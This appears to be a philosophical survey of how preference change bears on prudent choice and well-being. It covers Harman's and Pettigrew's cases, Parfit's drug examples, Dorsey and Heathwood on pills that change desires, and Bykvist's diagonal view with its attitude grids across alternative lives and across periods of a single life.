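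Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows how deferring to the preferences held after the change can go wrong. Deborah wants a child and could conceive now or in three months. She has a virus, and a child conceived while she carries it would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. The virus will be gone in three months, so she now strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceived now, she would come to love the child so much that she would prefer having had that child to having had any other.

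Suppose Deborah is leaning towards conceiving now and checks her decision in the way Harman describes:

1. I will be glad that I conceived now, and my gladness will be reasonable and won't come from misleading evidence.
2. If I can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse placed to judge, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to conceive at once.
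4. So I should conceive at once.

The second premise is a version of the Reflection Principle for desires. One could try to save the principle by denying the first premise, on the grounds that love will cloud Deborah's judgement. Harman rejects this move, using the example of a girl who has a child at 14. As an adult, the mother may see clearly that it would have been better to wait, and still not wish that she had, because she loves the child she has. Parfit had already used the same example. He thinks it would have been better if the girl had waited, because a child born later would have had a better start in life. But if she loves her actual child, it need not be irrational for her to have no regrets about what she did.

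Harman therefore rejects the second premise. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her child, and before she conceived there was no child to love. Deborah's later gladness will likewise be a response to a child who exists only because of the choice, so when she chooses, she does not yet have that reason for the preference.

This also explains why the reasoning works when Harman is deciding whether to spend the evening on her paper. Working is the better choice, which is why she should do it and why she will be glad she did, so her gladness is a sign that she chose rightly. Gladness is not a reliable sign when it has another source. Harman lists several, including misleading evidence, love for a particular person, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

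That last source is directly relevant to Aneri. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime, knowing that this would make her tougher and more respectful of authority and that she would come to value both changes. She admits that "I'll be glad I did it" sounds better here than for the 14-year-old, but thinks it fails for the same reason. In one of her more contentious examples, she applies the argument to parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby, assuming that it is considerably worse to be deaf than to hear. Pettigrew disagrees with her treatment of the disability literature, but agrees that Deborah should wait.

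### Which later self?

Deborah would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the child she had then and would not wish she had conceived earlier. If expecting to be glad about a choice showed that she should make it, she should both conceive now and wait. Each option leads to a different later self, so telling her to follow "the later self" doesn't identify whom to follow until she has chosen. Cheragh has the opposite problem, since she will regret whichever choice she makes about her novel.

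A weaker rule would make any choice permissible if the person would be glad of it. But this would permit Deborah to conceive now, which seemed wrong in the first place.

Another possibility is to choose whichever option one would be *more* glad of. Parfit suggests something like this for deciding which life would be better for someone. He imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* when he could have gone to a party. He never regrets it, but he would never have regretted the party either. If the absence of regret showed that an evening was better, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit therefore compares the preferences he would have had in both cases. If he would have been only mildly glad about the party and is extremely glad about the play, the play gave him the better evening.

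Harman describes a case in which it is bad advice to choose whatever you would be more glad to have chosen, though that seems right for deciding how to spend an evening. Mary has four children and is barely managing. With a fifth, she and the other four would all be considerably worse off. If she has no more children, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible. If she has a fifth, she will love it, and the thought of its not existing will be unbearable. She would be far more intensely glad to have had the child, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does, but she still shouldn't have it.

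Pettigrew goes further than Harman and thinks this reasoning is always mistaken without further premises, even about how to spend an evening. The reasoning ignores what the person wants now. It also makes the wrong comparison. Being glad of a choice means preferring the life one has to the life one would otherwise have had, which doesn't measure how much one values either. He imagines two pills. The first makes him love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The second makes him hate the sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less. He can take the first pill and eat sorbet, or take the second and eat ice cream. Either way, he will then prefer ice cream, so he will be glad of his choice only if he takes the second pill. But he should obviously take the first, because he will love the dessert he eats rather than hate it.

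The example assumes that his later preference is for ice cream itself. If he instead wants to enjoy his dessert, then after the first pill he will be happy with the sorbet and won't envy someone who is eating ice cream and disgusted by it. But it is still true in general that a self can be glad of a choice because the alternative looks even worse to her, and still think very little of the life she has.

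### Preferences made to order

If the later self's satisfaction settled the matter, one could justify a choice by creating a self who is easy to satisfy. Parfit imagines offering someone an addictive drug that would make them wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful, but going without the injection for more than an hour would become very painful. Parfit guarantees a lifetime's supply. Most people would refuse, and if he injected them anyway, they would go on regretting the addiction.

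Theories that Parfit calls "summative" judge how well a person's life goes by adding up the fulfilment of all her desires, with stronger desires counting for more. Suppose, for illustration, that an addict's desire for a drug counts for 5 each morning and is always met, while her standing wish not to be an addict counts for 1 a day. On a summative theory, the drug improves her life by 4 a day for as long as she lives. Parfit finds this implausible. He considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, but this would exclude too much. Someone in agony wants it to stop and would rather not have that desire, and it would be absurd to conclude that the agony isn't bad for her.

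Parfit therefore proposes counting only "global" desires, which are about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. The addict wants each injection, but when she considers her addiction as a whole, she wishes she didn't have it. On this theory, the drug makes her life worse. Parfit also thinks the theory gives the right answer to a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is always barely worth living. Adding up small daily satisfactions would eventually favour the endless life, but he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he led.

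Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that Parfit's drug case is possible. Parfit's own view is that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. On that view, an addict who badly wants the injection, knows she is getting it and still wants it as it happens would be enjoying it. If the habit is also harmless, it looks much like a daily craving for coffee. Heathwood also finds the idea of a global desire unclear, because a person can consider this morning's injection as a whole too. He doubts that global desires should always take priority. Someone with a severe religious upbringing may disapprove of innocent pleasures that she has every day, but her life might still be better with them.

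Even if we accept Parfit's proposal, it helps only when the change leaves the person's global desires alone. The addict's earlier and later selves agree that she would be better off without the drug, but Aneri's disagree about joining the police, because training would change what she wants from her career as a whole. Heathwood describes a more thorough change, in which a billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with new friends you don't want and a career that doesn't interest you. A pill will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life, and the new life will fulfil far more of your desires than the old one would have.

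Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, but says he would turn it down without a second thought and that refusing doesn't seem irrational. If he is right about both, the later self's satisfaction can show which life would be better for a person without showing which she should choose. A government that steers people into choices they approve of only afterwards faces the same problem. Heathwood leaves open what makes the refusal rational.

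*Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (Dorsey, 2018) describes Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or she can take a pill that will permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. Suppose she would pass the tests, and the new desire would be as strong as the old one. Her desires would then be equally well fulfilled either way, yet it seems she should take the tests. Counting only the desires she would have if she were fully informed and rational doesn't explain why, because the pill could change those too.

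Dorsey distinguishes a person's "welfare score" (how well off she would be overall) from her "prudential ordering" (a ranking of what would be good for her given her preferences). He argues that her reasons come from the ordering. Being an astronaut is in Faith's ordering, so she has a reason to become one. The pill would only change what is in the ordering. Dorsey calls taking it "aprudent", meaning that self-interest counts neither for nor against it, whereas failing to become an astronaut would be imprudent.

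Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, objects that people sometimes have a self-interested reason to change what they want. A man who badly wants to be taller would be better off if he could become content with his height. Someone who longs to be a violinist but has no talent for music might be much happier if she came to want a career in engineering, which she is gifted at. Yu thinks Faith's case seems different because a realistic pilot would have other desires that taking the pill would frustrate, such as wanting to keep the ambitions that are central to who she is and not wanting a drug to alter her mind. This is plausible about most people, but it has less force if the pill also removes those desires.

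Dorsey can accommodate some of Yu's cases. He allows that a higher welfare score might provide a weak reason, which could be enough to justify taking a pill to remove a passing whim. The would-be violinist is a harder case for him, because her ambition is not a whim and is making her miserable.

Dorsey also distinguishes preferences a person will have anyway from those her choice would create. He accepts that a person's future preference can give her a reason now, as long as she hasn't altered it. Fernando will later want to provide for his children whatever he decides about the pension offer, so that wish would count in his decision. Aneri would come to like conformity only by joining the police, so the prospect of satisfying that preference would give her at most a weak reason to join.

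## Judging each life by the self who would live it

Deborah can't simply follow her later self, because each option would give her a different later self. She could instead let each possible self judge only the life that self would lead, and then compare the judgements. This is called the diagonal view, because those judgements lie on the diagonal of an attitude grid with one row and one column for each life.

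Bykvist defends the view with two main examples. In the first, a philosopher can take a teaching job in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler, and she will come to prefer whichever she chooses. In the second, a person deciding whether to marry will wish for the opposite of whatever they choose. If they marry, they will develop perfectionist ideas about marriage and find that their own falls short. If they stay single, they will have more modest standards and would rather be married.

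These cases raise a problem even for people who think a good life takes more than getting what one wants. Some philosophers hold that a life goes well when it has objective worth and the person also endorses it. If they let preferences break ties between equally worthy lives, they must decide whose preferences to use.

### What the numbers in the grid mean

Bykvist starts from what a person favours, meaning roughly what she tends to pursue, enjoy or see in a good light. He does not use a weaker definition, on which wanting something is just preferring to have it rather than not. By that definition, most people want not to have a headache, but few feel anything positive about not having one, and it would be odd if a person could improve her life by acquiring more wishes of this kind and then satisfying them. In his grids, a positive number means that a self favours a life, a negative number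 that she disfavours it, and zero that she is indifferent. Zero therefore has a fixed meaning, unlike zero on a thermometer, which is set by convention.

The grids rest on several simplifications. Each self keeps the same attitudes, at the same strength, throughout a life, and all the lives last equally long. Every self has some attitude to every life, and these attitudes concern whole lives, not just the career or the marriage within them. Bykvist also assumes that the attitudes have already passed whatever tests of rationality, autonomy and authenticity a theory of well-being imposes. By rationality he means only that each self's preferences are consistent, so different selves can still disagree. He doubts that fuller information would always make them agree. *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (Bykvist 2022) later addressed the separate problem of attitudes that change during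 a life.

### Two principles and a contradiction

Bykvist begins with two principles that look safe for anyone who thinks that people's attitudes determine how well off they are:

- World-Bound Well-Being: a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while living it.
- Dominance: if a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she lived, then the first life is better for her than the second.

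He then supposes that someone can lead either of two lives and would have these attitudes:

| | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self who lives life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Self who lives life 2 | 8 | 6 |

The two principles now lead to a contradiction:

1. The self who lives life 1 is indifferent to it. By World-Bound Well-Being, life 1 is not good for her.
2. The self who lives life 2 favours it. By World-Bound Well-Being, life 2 is good for her.
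3. A person can't be better off in a life that isn't good for her than in one that is. So life 1 is not better for her than life 2.
4. Both selves prefer life 1 to life 2, one by 0 to −2 and the other by 8 to 6. By Dominance, life 1 is better for her than life 2.
5. So life 1 both is and is not better for her than life 2.

The derivation uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether the numbers on the diagonal are above zero. It never compares the strength of one self's attitudes with that of the other's, so it holds even if different selves share no scale. Bykvist's *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010) presents a similar clash between the claim that desires determine what is good for a person and the claim that she must prefer what is better for her.

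### Relative and actual preferences

The usual way to remove a contradiction is to make the conflicting claims relative to something. Neither life is good relative to the first self, both are good relative to the second, and life 1 is better relative to each self. These statements are consistent, but they only repeat the grid. The person already knew what each self would think, and she wanted to know which life would be better for her.

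She might instead go by her actual preferences, which can mean two things. On the shifting reading, these are the preferences she has in whichever life comes about. If she goes to Oxford, the philosopher's life is better for her, and if she goes to Sweden, the fiddler's life is. Bykvist objects that a life could then be better for someone even though it would not be better for her if she led it. For example, if a fiddler preferred Oxford but would lose that preference by going there, Oxford would be better for her as long as she stayed away.

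The shifting reading is also useless for deciding what to do. The philosopher would have to know where she will go before she could work out where she should go. But if she believes she will go to Oxford, she has nothing left to decide, and if she believes she won't, she no longer regards going as a serious possibility. One could instead call an option right if it would be best by the preferences the person would have after taking it. Both jobs would then be right for the philosopher, but neither option would be right in the marriage case.

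On the fixed reading, "actual" always refers to the preferences people have in the actual world, even when they are considering how things might have gone. If the philosopher in fact goes to Oxford, her preferences there also determine how good life as a fiddler would have been for her. This makes the standard stable, but Bykvist points out that it can't be used for people who never exist. A couple might wonder which of two upbringings would have been better for a child they decided not to have, but that child has no actual preferences. Much of the appeal of preference-based theories is that they adjust to the person concerned. The fixed reading gives this up, because it judges the fiddler's life by the Oxford philosopher's preferences, however different the fiddler's character would have been.

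### Comparing preferences only

Economists, and philosophers who think like them, may prefer to drop World-Bound Well-Being. They can say that nothing is good or bad for a person in absolute terms, and that there are only facts about what is better or worse for her, which her preferences between options determine. They can then keep Dominance and conclude that life 1 is better in the grid above. But the person would be indifferent to life 1 if she led it, and she would favour life 2. A defender might answer that in life 2 she would regret not having life 1, and that preventing complaints matters more than giving people what they favour. The following grid contains nothing to regret:

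| | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self who lives life 1 | −20 | −20 |
| Self who lives life 2 | 20 | 20 |

Neither self prefers one life to the other. Someone who looks only at preferences between lives must therefore call the two lives equally good, although the person would detest life 1 and love life 2. Bykvist calls this conclusion absurd, and the case is probably his most convincing example.

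Dominance also causes trouble on its own when there are three lives, A, B and C:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self who lives A | C | A | B |
| Self who lives B | A | B | C |
| Self who lives C | B | C | A |

Suppose a person could live one of three lives, A, B or C. The selves who would live A and B both prefer A to B, so A is better than B. The selves who would live B and C both prefer B to C, so B is better than C. But the selves who would live C and A both prefer C to A, so C is better than A. Each self's ranking is consistent, yet every life is worse than one of the others. Some philosophers think that "better than" can be cyclic in this way. Even if they are right, a person who wants to choose the best of the three lives cannot do so, because none of them is best.

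### Adding up what every self thinks of a life

Another way to get a single value for each life is to add up the numbers in its column, which counts every possible self's attitude to that life. The sum can't include every logically possible attitude, because each liking would be cancelled out by an equal and opposite dislike. Suppose it includes only the selves she could really become. Two of them are indifferent to life 1 and value life 2 at 20, so life 2 leads by 40 to 0. Then a third life becomes available, and the self who would live it values life 1 at 50 and life 2 at 5. Life 1 now leads by 50 to 45. Bykvist sees no reason why this third self should affect the comparison, given that she is no better informed or more rational than the others.

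One could exclude her by counting only the selves who would live one of the two lives being compared. But in the grid with −20 and 20, both columns then add up to 0, so the hated life and the loved life tie again. Giving extra weight to the self who lives the life would break the tie. If her attitude counts double, life 1 scores −40 + 20 = −20 and life 2 scores −20 + 40 = 20. Bykvist's deeper objection is that the other self's attitude shouldn't count at all. He asks why it should matter that someone would have hated the idea of a life had she lived differently, if she would love living it and have no regrets.

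Bricker had considered adding up columns in 1980, to stop people from counting as prudent because they had drugged themselves into contentment. Most of the people someone might have been would presumably disapprove of the drug, which would lower the drugged life's score. Bricker rejected the idea because these possible selves would also judge the life the person actually leads. They are "a pretty shabby lot", since for every mistake the person might have made, one of them made it.

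### Regret and frustrated preferences

The remaining option is to use the rows, so that how well off a self is depends partly on how she regards the lives she isn't living. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, agrees with Bykvist that someone whose choice will create one of two future selves should create the one who will be better off. But he suggests several other things that might affect how well off a self is, beginning with regret.

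Suppose the self who lives life 1 values it at 5 and life 2 at 2, while the self who lives life 2 values it at 5 and life 1 at 10. Both give their own life the same score, but only the second would rather have the other life. A simple way to include this regret is to take each self's score for her own life and subtract the gap between it and her highest score for any life. Life 1 keeps its score of 5, and life 2 falls to 5 − (10 − 5) = 0.

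Bykvist admits that this looks plausible but finds two problems. First, it makes the comparison between two lives depend on other lives. The two selves in the example are indifferent to life 1 and value life 2 at 20. If we add a third life that the first self values at 0 and the second at 100, life 1 scores 0 − 20 = −20 and life 2 scores 20 − 80 = −60. Life 2 now ranks below life 1 and no longer counts as good, although both selves prefer it to life 1 and the person would favour it if she lived it. The third life might not even be one she could have had.

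The second problem is double counting. McKerlie describes someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that did justice to his best ideas. Bykvist agrees that the regret matters to how well off he is. But the numbers in the grid represent attitudes to whole lives, so they should already reflect what he thinks of having both that career and that regret. Subtracting something for the regret would count it twice.

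This deals with regret as a feeling, but a person can prefer another life without feeling bad about it. McKerlie's second suggestion is that frustrated preferences in themselves make a life worse. Bykvist replies that even someone who leads the life she ranks first has many unmet preferences, such as preferring her second-ranked life to her third, and these hardly make her worse off. One could count only preferences for lives she ranks above her own, but Bykvist then asks how the absence of such a life could harm her if it causes no unwanted feelings. She is missing something good, but that doesn't mean anything bad has happened to her.

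He answers similarly when it is suggested that it is bad for a person if a life she favours doesn't come about. She may favour dozens of possible lives, and if she has the one she favours most, it would be strange to pity her for missing the rest.

These replies don't quite show that preferences between lives never matter. McKerlie discusses an example in which both future selves would prefer being married, but the married self would hate his life and the single self would love his. Bykvist thinks it obvious that the person should stay single, and McKerlie suspects that this judgement depends on giving preferences between lives no weight against absolute likes and dislikes. But the example shows only that the difference between hating and loving one's life outweighs such a preference. Someone could accept this and still use preferences between lives to break ties, as when two selves each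 value their own life at 5.

### The diagonal view

Bykvist keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up Dominance. If Uₓ(x) is how strongly the self who lives x favours x, then:

x is better for the person than y if and only if Uₓ(x) > Uᵧ(y)

A life is good for her if its number is above zero, bad if below zero and neutral if zero. Each life gets one number, which doesn't depend on which life she ends up living, so the ranking can't change with her choice or be circular.

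In the table below, the first life in the career case is Oxford and the second is Sweden. The last row uses the two selves Aneri might become.

| | How the first self values each life | How the second self values each life | On the diagonal | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford or Sweden | 0, −2 | 6, 8 | 0 and 8 | Sweden |
| Married or single | −2, 0 | 8, 6 | −2 and 6 | single |
| Conservation or police | 6, 2 | 4, 7 | 6 and 7 | police |

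In the career case, the person would be indifferent to life in Oxford and would favour life in Sweden. In the marriage case, they would dislike being married and like being single, even though the single self would always rather be married. Both results depend only on whether the numbers are positive, negative or zero. Aneri would favour either life, so ranking her two lives depends on whether 7 for one self really is more than 6 for another. If the selves have no common scale, the diagonal view still ranks the lives in Bykvist's two cases but not in Aneri's.

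The view depends on the notion of favouring a life in itself, which someone might find mysterious. Bykvist replies that one can define favouring something as preferring it to a thing one is indifferent to.

The diagonal view also explains what goes wrong when people ask whether they will be glad of a choice. Whether they are glad depends on how one self values the different options, which are the numbers within one row, whereas the diagonal view compares how much each self values what that self gets. In Pettigrew's two-pill example, the better choice on this view is therefore the pill that would make him love the sorbet he ate.

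Bricker reached nearly the same view decades earlier, though he did not distinguish favouring from disfavouring and indifference. He describes a would-be philosopher who must choose between his only job offer, in the Black Hills of Wyoming, and driving a taxi in New York. The man now dislikes the idea of country life, and would go on disliking it as a taxi driver. But if he moved, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and be far more satisfied with his life than he would be as a taxi driver. Bricker judges that moving would be prudent, and he considers it irrelevant how the man would have felt about Wyoming if he had never gone.

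Nobody chooses a whole life at once, so Bricker extends the idea to single acts. An act is ideally prudent if it doesn't rule out the best life still available to the agent. This standard suits an agent who will go on choosing prudently. It is less helpful to someone who expects to choose badly later, since an act that leaves the best life open may also lead most easily to a terrible one.

### The artist who would be a happy banker

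On the diagonal view, a person's present ideals don't count in judging a life in which she would no longer hold them. Aneri may think that constant obedience makes people worse, but this doesn't lower the police career's score, because she wouldn't think so as an officer.

Voorhoeve develops this objection in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*. Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would acquire a banker's preferences without being coerced or manipulated, and then have a successful career. On Voorhoeve's scale, a person with a given set of preferences rates combinations of circumstances and preferences from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). With his artist's preferences, Paul rates his present situation 0.8 and life as a successful banker with a banker's preferences 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate his new situation 1.

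The diagonal view compares 0.8 with 1 and so counts the change as an improvement. This implies that money to keep Paul painting would do less for his welfare than a place at business school. Voorhoeve thinks this overlooks people's important interest in shaping their own preferences. Someone committed to art wants to go on caring about painting as well as to paint, much as a good friend wants to go on caring about her friend. A person could hardly be committed to anything without a wish of this kind.

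A defender of the diagonal view can point out that it gives Paul's commitment some weight. His 0.8 already includes his satisfaction at having an artist's preferences, so the commitment raises the value of the artist's life, though it doesn't lower the value of the banker's. The defender can also object to lowering the value of the banker's life. If Paul became a banker anyway and then had a chance to turn back into an artist, changing back would make him better off by his original preferences, but he would now see it as a disaster. Voorhoeve agrees that it would be wrong to measure the banker's welfare by values he no longer holds.

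Because both methods have serious problems, Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can recognize, such as health, leisure, success in one's main projects and the means to maintain or develop the values one wants to have. The last item would give Paul's commitment some weight. But the list may not settle his choice, since he would have more wealth as a banker and would keep his values as an artist, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

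### Becoming easy to please

The diagonal view also seems to recommend becoming a person who would be pleased with almost anything. Some versions of this objection fail. Bricker imagines a pill that turns a person into the willing slave of a wicked master. It gives them a miserable life, but also makes them prefer whatever happens to anything that could have happened instead. A theory based only on whether people prefer their own lives to the alternatives would imply that taking the pill is prudent. But a person can prefer their life to every other and still think it awful. The slave's life has a negative score even by the slave's own preferences, so taking the pill is the worst choice available on the diagonal view.

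His complacency pill is harder to deal with. Anyone who takes it becomes completely satisfied with their circumstances, whatever they are. Suppose someone abhors the idea of taking the pill, and always would if they never took it, but would be more satisfied after taking it than they would ever be without it. The diagonal view seems to imply that they should take it.

Bricker replies that he doubts the ever-complacent person would still be him. If a sharp enough break in someone's preferences amounts to death, taking the pill is a kind of suicide, and it is prudent only if every other future is worse than not existing. He suspects that survival can be a matter of degree, and that a full theory of prudence would have to account for this. This reply may work for the pill, but it doesn't help with smaller changes. Police training would not kill Aneri, nor would a slow decline in her ambitions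 over twenty years. The reply could also have an implausible implication, because if large changes in preference were partly like dying, many people would have a strong self-interested reason not to become parents.

A defender of the diagonal view could instead reply that Bykvist, for simplicity, assumes the attitudes in his grids have already passed tests of autonomy and authenticity, which satisfaction produced by a pill might fail. But then the verdict on the pill would depend mostly on those tests. They would have to exclude the complacency pill without excluding parenthood, which also changes people in ways they don't control, and the diagonal view gives no way to draw that line.

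The third response is to accept the result. Heathwood (2024) argues in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change...* that adapting one's desires to the world is as prudent as adapting the world to one's desires. He mainly disputes Dorsey's judgement that Faith has more reason to become an astronaut than to take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Heathwood thinks three features of the example distort people's reactions to it: most people dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, and being an astronaut seems the greater achievement.

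Heathwood describes a case in which Riesen has to paint his new house white or grey. The colours cost the same and last equally well, and he has never thought about the choice before. He now prefers white, but he would come to prefer grey if he thought a little longer, even without learning anything new. Whichever he picks, he will always be glad of it. If preferences that depend on a choice could never count in its favour, Riesen would have more reason to pick white at once than to go on thinking and pick grey. Heathwood finds this implausible, since it makes no difference to Riesen's interests which he does.

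In another of his cases, Steven has severe depression and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where he will stay for the rest of his life. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He is too depressed to care now about either the weather or his future enjoyment of it. He should clearly take the drug that would make him prefer the cold, and the reason seems to be a preference he will have only if he takes it.

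Heathwood's cases are good evidence that preferences created by a choice can count in its favour, but weaker evidence that nothing else counts. Steven has no current preference that the new one would displace, and Riesen has only a mild taste for white paint. Neither thinks the person he might become would be wrong about something important, as Aneri may think about the officer.

### What well-being leaves out

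The best defence of the diagonal view is probably that it is only a theory of which life would be better for Aneri. Her question is broader, because people have reasons to do things that aren't good for them. Parfit's young Russian could agree that he would be better off as a contented landowner and still sign away the estates, because he cares about the peasants. Heathwood's refusal of the billionaire's pill can be explained in the same way. Someone who accepts the diagonal view can therefore say that Aneri would be better off in the police, but that her ideals may still give her a good reason not to join.

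This defence suits Bykvist's 2007 paper on well-being better than the earlier one, which applies the same view to what a person prudentially ought to do. Aneri could still deny that prudence settles what she should do. But her objection to obedience is partly about what kind of person she should be and what kind of life she should have, and these concerns lie less obviously outside her own interests than the Russian's do. If they do lie outside them, the view gives her no guidance about how much they should count against the extra point for police work.

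Aneri's life also doesn't fit the grid's simplifying assumption that each self holds the same attitudes for a whole life, so her present self does not appear on the diagonal. If she joins the police, her life will include years in which she valued self-direction and years in which she no longer did. Two selves will then have lived that life, and anyone who applies the diagonal view to her has to decide how to combine their judgements.

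## When attitudes change within a single life

An attitude grid can represent the successive selves of one life, such as Aneri the recruit and Aneri the officer, if its columns stand for periods instead of alternative lives. Successive periods all happen, so each self actually has attitudes to the other's time. The recruit may object to what she will be doing at fifty, and the fifty-year-old officer may be embarrassed by the recruit. When two lives are alternatives, only one happens, so the self who would have lived the other never exists. This is partly why Bykvist could ask why it should matter that someone would have hated a life she in fact loves.

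Nagel's young man, who loves risk and will come to love tranquillity, is the usual example. Suppose he gets what he wants at each age. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, gives his attitudes these numbers:

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 |

Each number represents a self's overall attitude to everything that happens in a period. The two periods are equally long, and both selves' attitudes are measured on the same scale.

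People often ask how well off someone is in different periods of life. In *Well-Being at a Time*, Bradley (2016) mentions that Ronald Reagan asked Americans in 1980 whether they were better off than they had been four years before. A theory that evaluates only whole lives can't answer that question.

### Three ways to score a period

The old man's dislike of his youth comes decades after the youth itself. A theory on which attitudes make things good or bad for people therefore has to say when the good or bad occurs. Bykvist distinguishes three theories by what they count as good for a person when she favours something and it happens:

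- On the attitude theory, her favouring it is what is good for her, because it is satisfied. The good belongs to the period in which she has the attitude.
- On the object theory, the thing she favours is good for her. The good belongs to the period in which that thing happens.
- On the satisfaction theory, the combination of the two is good for her. It falls within a single period only if she favours the thing while it is happening.

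Under the attitude theory, a period's score is the sum of the row for the self who lives then. Under the object theory, it is the sum of the period's column. Under the satisfaction theory, it is only the value in the diagonal cell where that row and column meet.

| | Youth | Old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude theory | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 |
| Object theory | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 |
| Satisfaction theory | 10 | 7 |

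On all three theories, his youth went better, though by different margins. One could apply any of them to the diagonal alone, ignoring attitudes to other periods. But Bykvist thinks these attitudes must count for something in a person's life, and that on the attitude and object theories, they can count only if they are assigned to a period. Moreno doubts that the theories imply these sums and uses their names only as labels for the three calculations.

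### Why Bykvist uses the diagonal

As with alternative lives, the diagonal gives a single answer, whereas ranking the periods relative to each self would only repeat the grid. The diagonal also works when a self has no attitude to the other period, as when a child is too young to grasp adult life or an old person has forgotten childhood. These are good reasons to prefer the diagonal to separate rankings for each self, but not to adding up rows or columns, which also gives each period one number, and the same number as the diagonal when the other cells are blank.

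A better argument against the row and column sums starts from the idea that nothing can be good for a person if she is indifferent to it. Bradley describes a girl who wants to be an astronaut and becomes one as an adult. Nobody would say that this gave her a wonderful childhood, or that failing would have given her a bad one. Yet on the attitude theory, her later success makes her childhood better. The object theory has the opposite fault, because it can imply that things are going well for someone who gets what he once wanted but no longer cares about. Bradley concludes that a desire theory should count something as good for a person at a time only if she wants it then and it is happening then, a condition the diagonal meets.

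Bykvist adds a counterexample to each of the rival theories, to the object theory in the first grid and to the attitude theory in the second.

| | Youth | Old age | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young self | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Old self | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Column sum | 0 | 0 | |

| | Youth | Old age | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young self | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Old self | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Column sum | −6 | 6 | |

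In the first grid, a woman dislikes being young and dreads old age even more, but once she is old she enjoys her life and thinks fondly of her youth. Both periods score 0 on the object theory. In the second, she dislikes being young but looks forward to old age, and once she is old she likes it and looks back on her youth with horror. Both periods score 0 on the attitude theory. In each grid she goes from disliking her life to liking it, which seems a clear improvement, and the diagonal rises from −2 to 4.

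### Two questions about one period

Moreno replies that the attitude and object theories answer different questions, so neither refutes the other. Suppose a man receives a watch and a ring when he is young and keeps both all his life. When he is young, he values the watch at 10 and the ring at −5. When he is old, he values the watch at −3 and the ring at 7. To find how well his possessions suit him while he is young, we add the values he gives the watch and the ring at that age and get 5. To find how good the watch is for him over his whole life, we add the values he gives it when young and when old and get 7.

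Periods are more confusing than watches because a person has attitudes both during a period and about it. Moreno therefore separates "How well off am I in this period?", which she answers with the row, from "How good is this period for me?", which she answers with the column. She thinks the diagonal doesn't give the answer to either question.

This gives her a reply to both counterexamples, because each life improves in one sense. In the first grid, the two periods are equally good for the woman, but she is better off when she is old, by 6 to −6. In the second, she is equally well off in both periods, but old age is better for her, by 6 to −6.

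The reply works for any life with two periods. The change along the diagonal is then always the average of the change in the row sums and the change in the column sums, so if the diagonal rises, at least one of the others must rise too. But this is no longer guaranteed when there are three periods:

| | Youth | Middle age | Old age | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young self | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
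| Middle-aged self | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Old self | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Column sum | 2 | 2 | 4 | |

This person dislikes being young and likes being middle-aged. Yet both of Moreno's answers imply that nothing improved from youth to middle age, because the young self's eagerness for old age and the old self's nostalgia for youth offset the difference. To deal with this case, she would need her other argument, that the intuition of improvement is unreliable.

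### Merely hypothetical attitudes

That argument uses the watch and the ring again. Suppose the man loses the watch while he is young and receives the ring only when he is old. The young self's −5 for the ring could mean that he would dislike having the ring now. That attitude is merely hypothetical, and nothing in his life frustrates it. The −5 could also mean that he actually minds that he will own a ring when he is old.

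On the hypothetical reading, the two selves don't disagree. In another of Moreno's examples, a young person loves grapes but knows that she will dislike them when she is old. If she rates eating grapes in old age highly, she is probably just imagining eating them now, and doesn't care whether her older self gets any. When neither self minds what happens in the other's period, only the diagonal of the grid matters, where each self rates its own period. Moreno suspects that people read Bykvist's grids this way without noticing. If the young self does mind what happens later, Moreno sees no reason to ignore this when judging how well off he is in youth just because what he minds happens later.

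Bykvist stipulates that the attitudes in his grids are unconditional, like the young Russian's wish for the peasants to have the land. Moreno can answer that readers' intuitions may not follow the stipulation. Bradley's astronaut case is a fairer test because the attitude is plainly not hypothetical. The girl actually wants her adult self to go into space, but her later doing so doesn't seem to make her childhood any better. Velleman (1991) makes the same observation in *Well-Being and Time* about someone who grows up in adversity and whose youthful hopes later come true. We might say that adulthood compensated for the bad years, but not that they weren't so bad after all.

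Moreno imagines the young self in the second grid saying that the knowledge and hope of a better future made life worth living. This is believable, but the young self has that hope while young, whether or not the better future arrives. If two girls are equally hopeful and only one becomes an astronaut, their childhoods were equally good in this respect, though they get different scores under the attitude theory. Bykvist treats pleasure about the past similarly. If being pleased now about the past makes a person better off now, the benefit may come from the present pleasure itself.

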